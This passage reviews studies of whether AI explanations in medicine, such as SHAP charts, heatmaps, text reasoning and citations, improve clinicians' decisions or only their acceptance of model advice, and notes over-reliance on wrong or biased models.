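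Hou and Wang did not measure whether any of the explanations improved decisions. They also removed examples with obviously wrong or irrelevant content, which are the most likely to show how clinicians react to a bad explanation. In practice, clinicians would have many errors to catch, because the classifier was correct for 87.9% of test patients, slightly less than the 89.6% achieved by predicting survival for everyone.

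Clinicians also like explanations that they don't fully understand. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, though one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." They supported the charts partly because the top-ranked measurements were the ones they expected.

### Acceptance and better decisions

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, Hur and colleagues (2025) measured how much clinicians accepted a model's advice. The clinicians saw the model's result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or the result with SHAP scores and an interpretation in clinical language. The study varied the order of these conditions (counterbalancing) so that practice would not favour one of them. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. Acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction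 and usability.

The measure of acceptance was weight of advice, the share of the distance to the model's answer that a clinician moves after seeing it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of death at 20%, sees that the model says 70%, and changes the estimate to 60%. The weight of advice is 40/50, or 0.8. It is 0.8 whether 70% of such patients die, in which case the doctor's estimate is now much better, or 20% die, in which case the model made a correct estimate worse. The study's findings therefore show that clinicians accepted the model's advice more, but not that they made better decisions.

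Later papers can easily confuse acceptance with correctness. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) cites the study as showing that natural-language explanations "outperform raw SHAP scores for clinical decision-making". That is true of acceptance, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the decisions were more often correct.

### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause.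 Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Each participant then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and half also saw explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered participants' accuracy by eleven points, and explanations recovered only about two of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The explanations may have helped modestly, but they did not restore participants' original accuracy.

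The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays, not highlighted text. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A doctor may not realise that a bright patch over the bones reflects the patient's age, whereas a highlight on "82-year-old" in a note would be much easier to interpret.

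It might not be easier to reject, though. One participant in Hou and Wang's survey was pleased that LIME gave so much weight to the patient's age. Age is a sensible predictor of death, so a clinician would have to judge whether the model gave it too much weight, which is hard to do from the shade of a highlight.

### Newer trials

Later image studies also found little benefit from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

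Explanations in words have stronger effects, both good and bad. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each participant saw the AI's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
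|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. Text explanations still did better overall because the AI was right in ten of every twelve cases. If the effects in the table stayed the same, text explanations would be better than no explanation only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. An explanation that does well in a trial could therefore do harm at a hospital where the model is less accurate.

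In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians may simply have had little accuracy to lose, since without AI their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Text explanations did not make them more accurate than predictions alone did, but they improved calibration, so the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI.

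*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations. In the study, 101 radiologists each received 20 cases, with scans and a description averaging 55 words. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

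The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis is less certain than its advantage over no AI. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which the formats were all right or all wrong. There is also little sign that the reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis.

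In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they answered questions with the help of a language model. The model's answers sometimes came with a supporting citation, which, like a highlight, points to evidence.

| Situation | Without supporting citation | With supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
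| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps own answer | 92% | 35% |

This is over-reliance. The citations were associated with 43 more corrections per 100 cases of the first kind and 57 more mistakes per 100 of the second. Physicians would benefit overall only if the first kind were at least 1.3 times as common as the second. However, citations were not assigned at random. Wrong answers with a supporting citation may have been more believable even without it, which would explain part of the difference.

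### Does highlighting save time?

The evidence on speed is more favourable, though it comes from tools that point people to information rather than from attribution scores. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts behind its answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and people checked the answers faster. The paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), reviewers worked faster and at least as accurately when a language model had already extracted values from patients' records. One likely reason for the accuracy result is that people searching many notes under time pressure overlook some mentions.

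*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags facts missing from a medical summary. Coverage of the missing facts rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this measure apparently counts a fact as covered if either the software or the clinician marked it. The clinicians independently marked only about half of the facts the software flagged. The only participants were three clinicians who were also co-authors.

More detailed explanations can also slow decisions. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the most detailed explanations did worse than the least detailed on every measure, most of all on decision time. Hou and Wang asked participants for their impressions of time saved but did not time them. Nine of the twelve who preferred LIME expected considerable or significant savings.

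### The dispute about single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general but not for making decisions about an individual patient. A clinician usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sound, so they rely on intuition. If the highlighted words look reasonable, the clinician feels reassured without good grounds. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

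Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images, as in their earlier work on semantic match. With health records, a clinician can compare a highlighted glucose value with other findings and report a suspected fault. They accept that people misread explanations, but say that researchers also misread p-values and nobody concludes that significance tests should be abandoned. They recommend better training and agree that explanations can't replace trials.

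The invented intensive-care note shows how a highlight could help. If "intubated" accounts for most of a high predicted risk, a doctor who knows the tube is there only because of planned surgery has good reason to discount the prediction, because the model lacks that information. But a highlight can also make a doctor reject a sound prediction. A doctor who sees "chest pain" highlighted in "denies chest pain" may conclude that the model has misread the note, even if it handled the denial correctly.

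So far, the experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues on images, where heatmaps did not keep biased models from misleading clinicians. The citation study suggests that presenting evidence as readable text doesn't solve the problem by itself. Spitzer and colleagues' results give the defenders some support, but for written reasoning rather than highlights. Hou and Wang's findings on preference and Hur and colleagues' findings on acceptance are compatible with either side, because people can like and follow an explanation whether or not it is right.

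Other safeguards don't depend on clinicians noticing that an explanation is misleading. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy in choosing treatments from 62% to 50%. Letting the AI withhold some predictions brought accuracy back up to 55% but also led to more false negatives. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

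None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to read notes with or without token highlights and measured their accuracy. Such a trial would need to include a known share of wrong model predictions and report results separately for right and wrong predictions. A third group could see highlights on randomly chosen medical terms. If this group followed the model's predictions as often as the group shown real attributions, the highlighting would be influencing clinicians regardless of the attribution scores.
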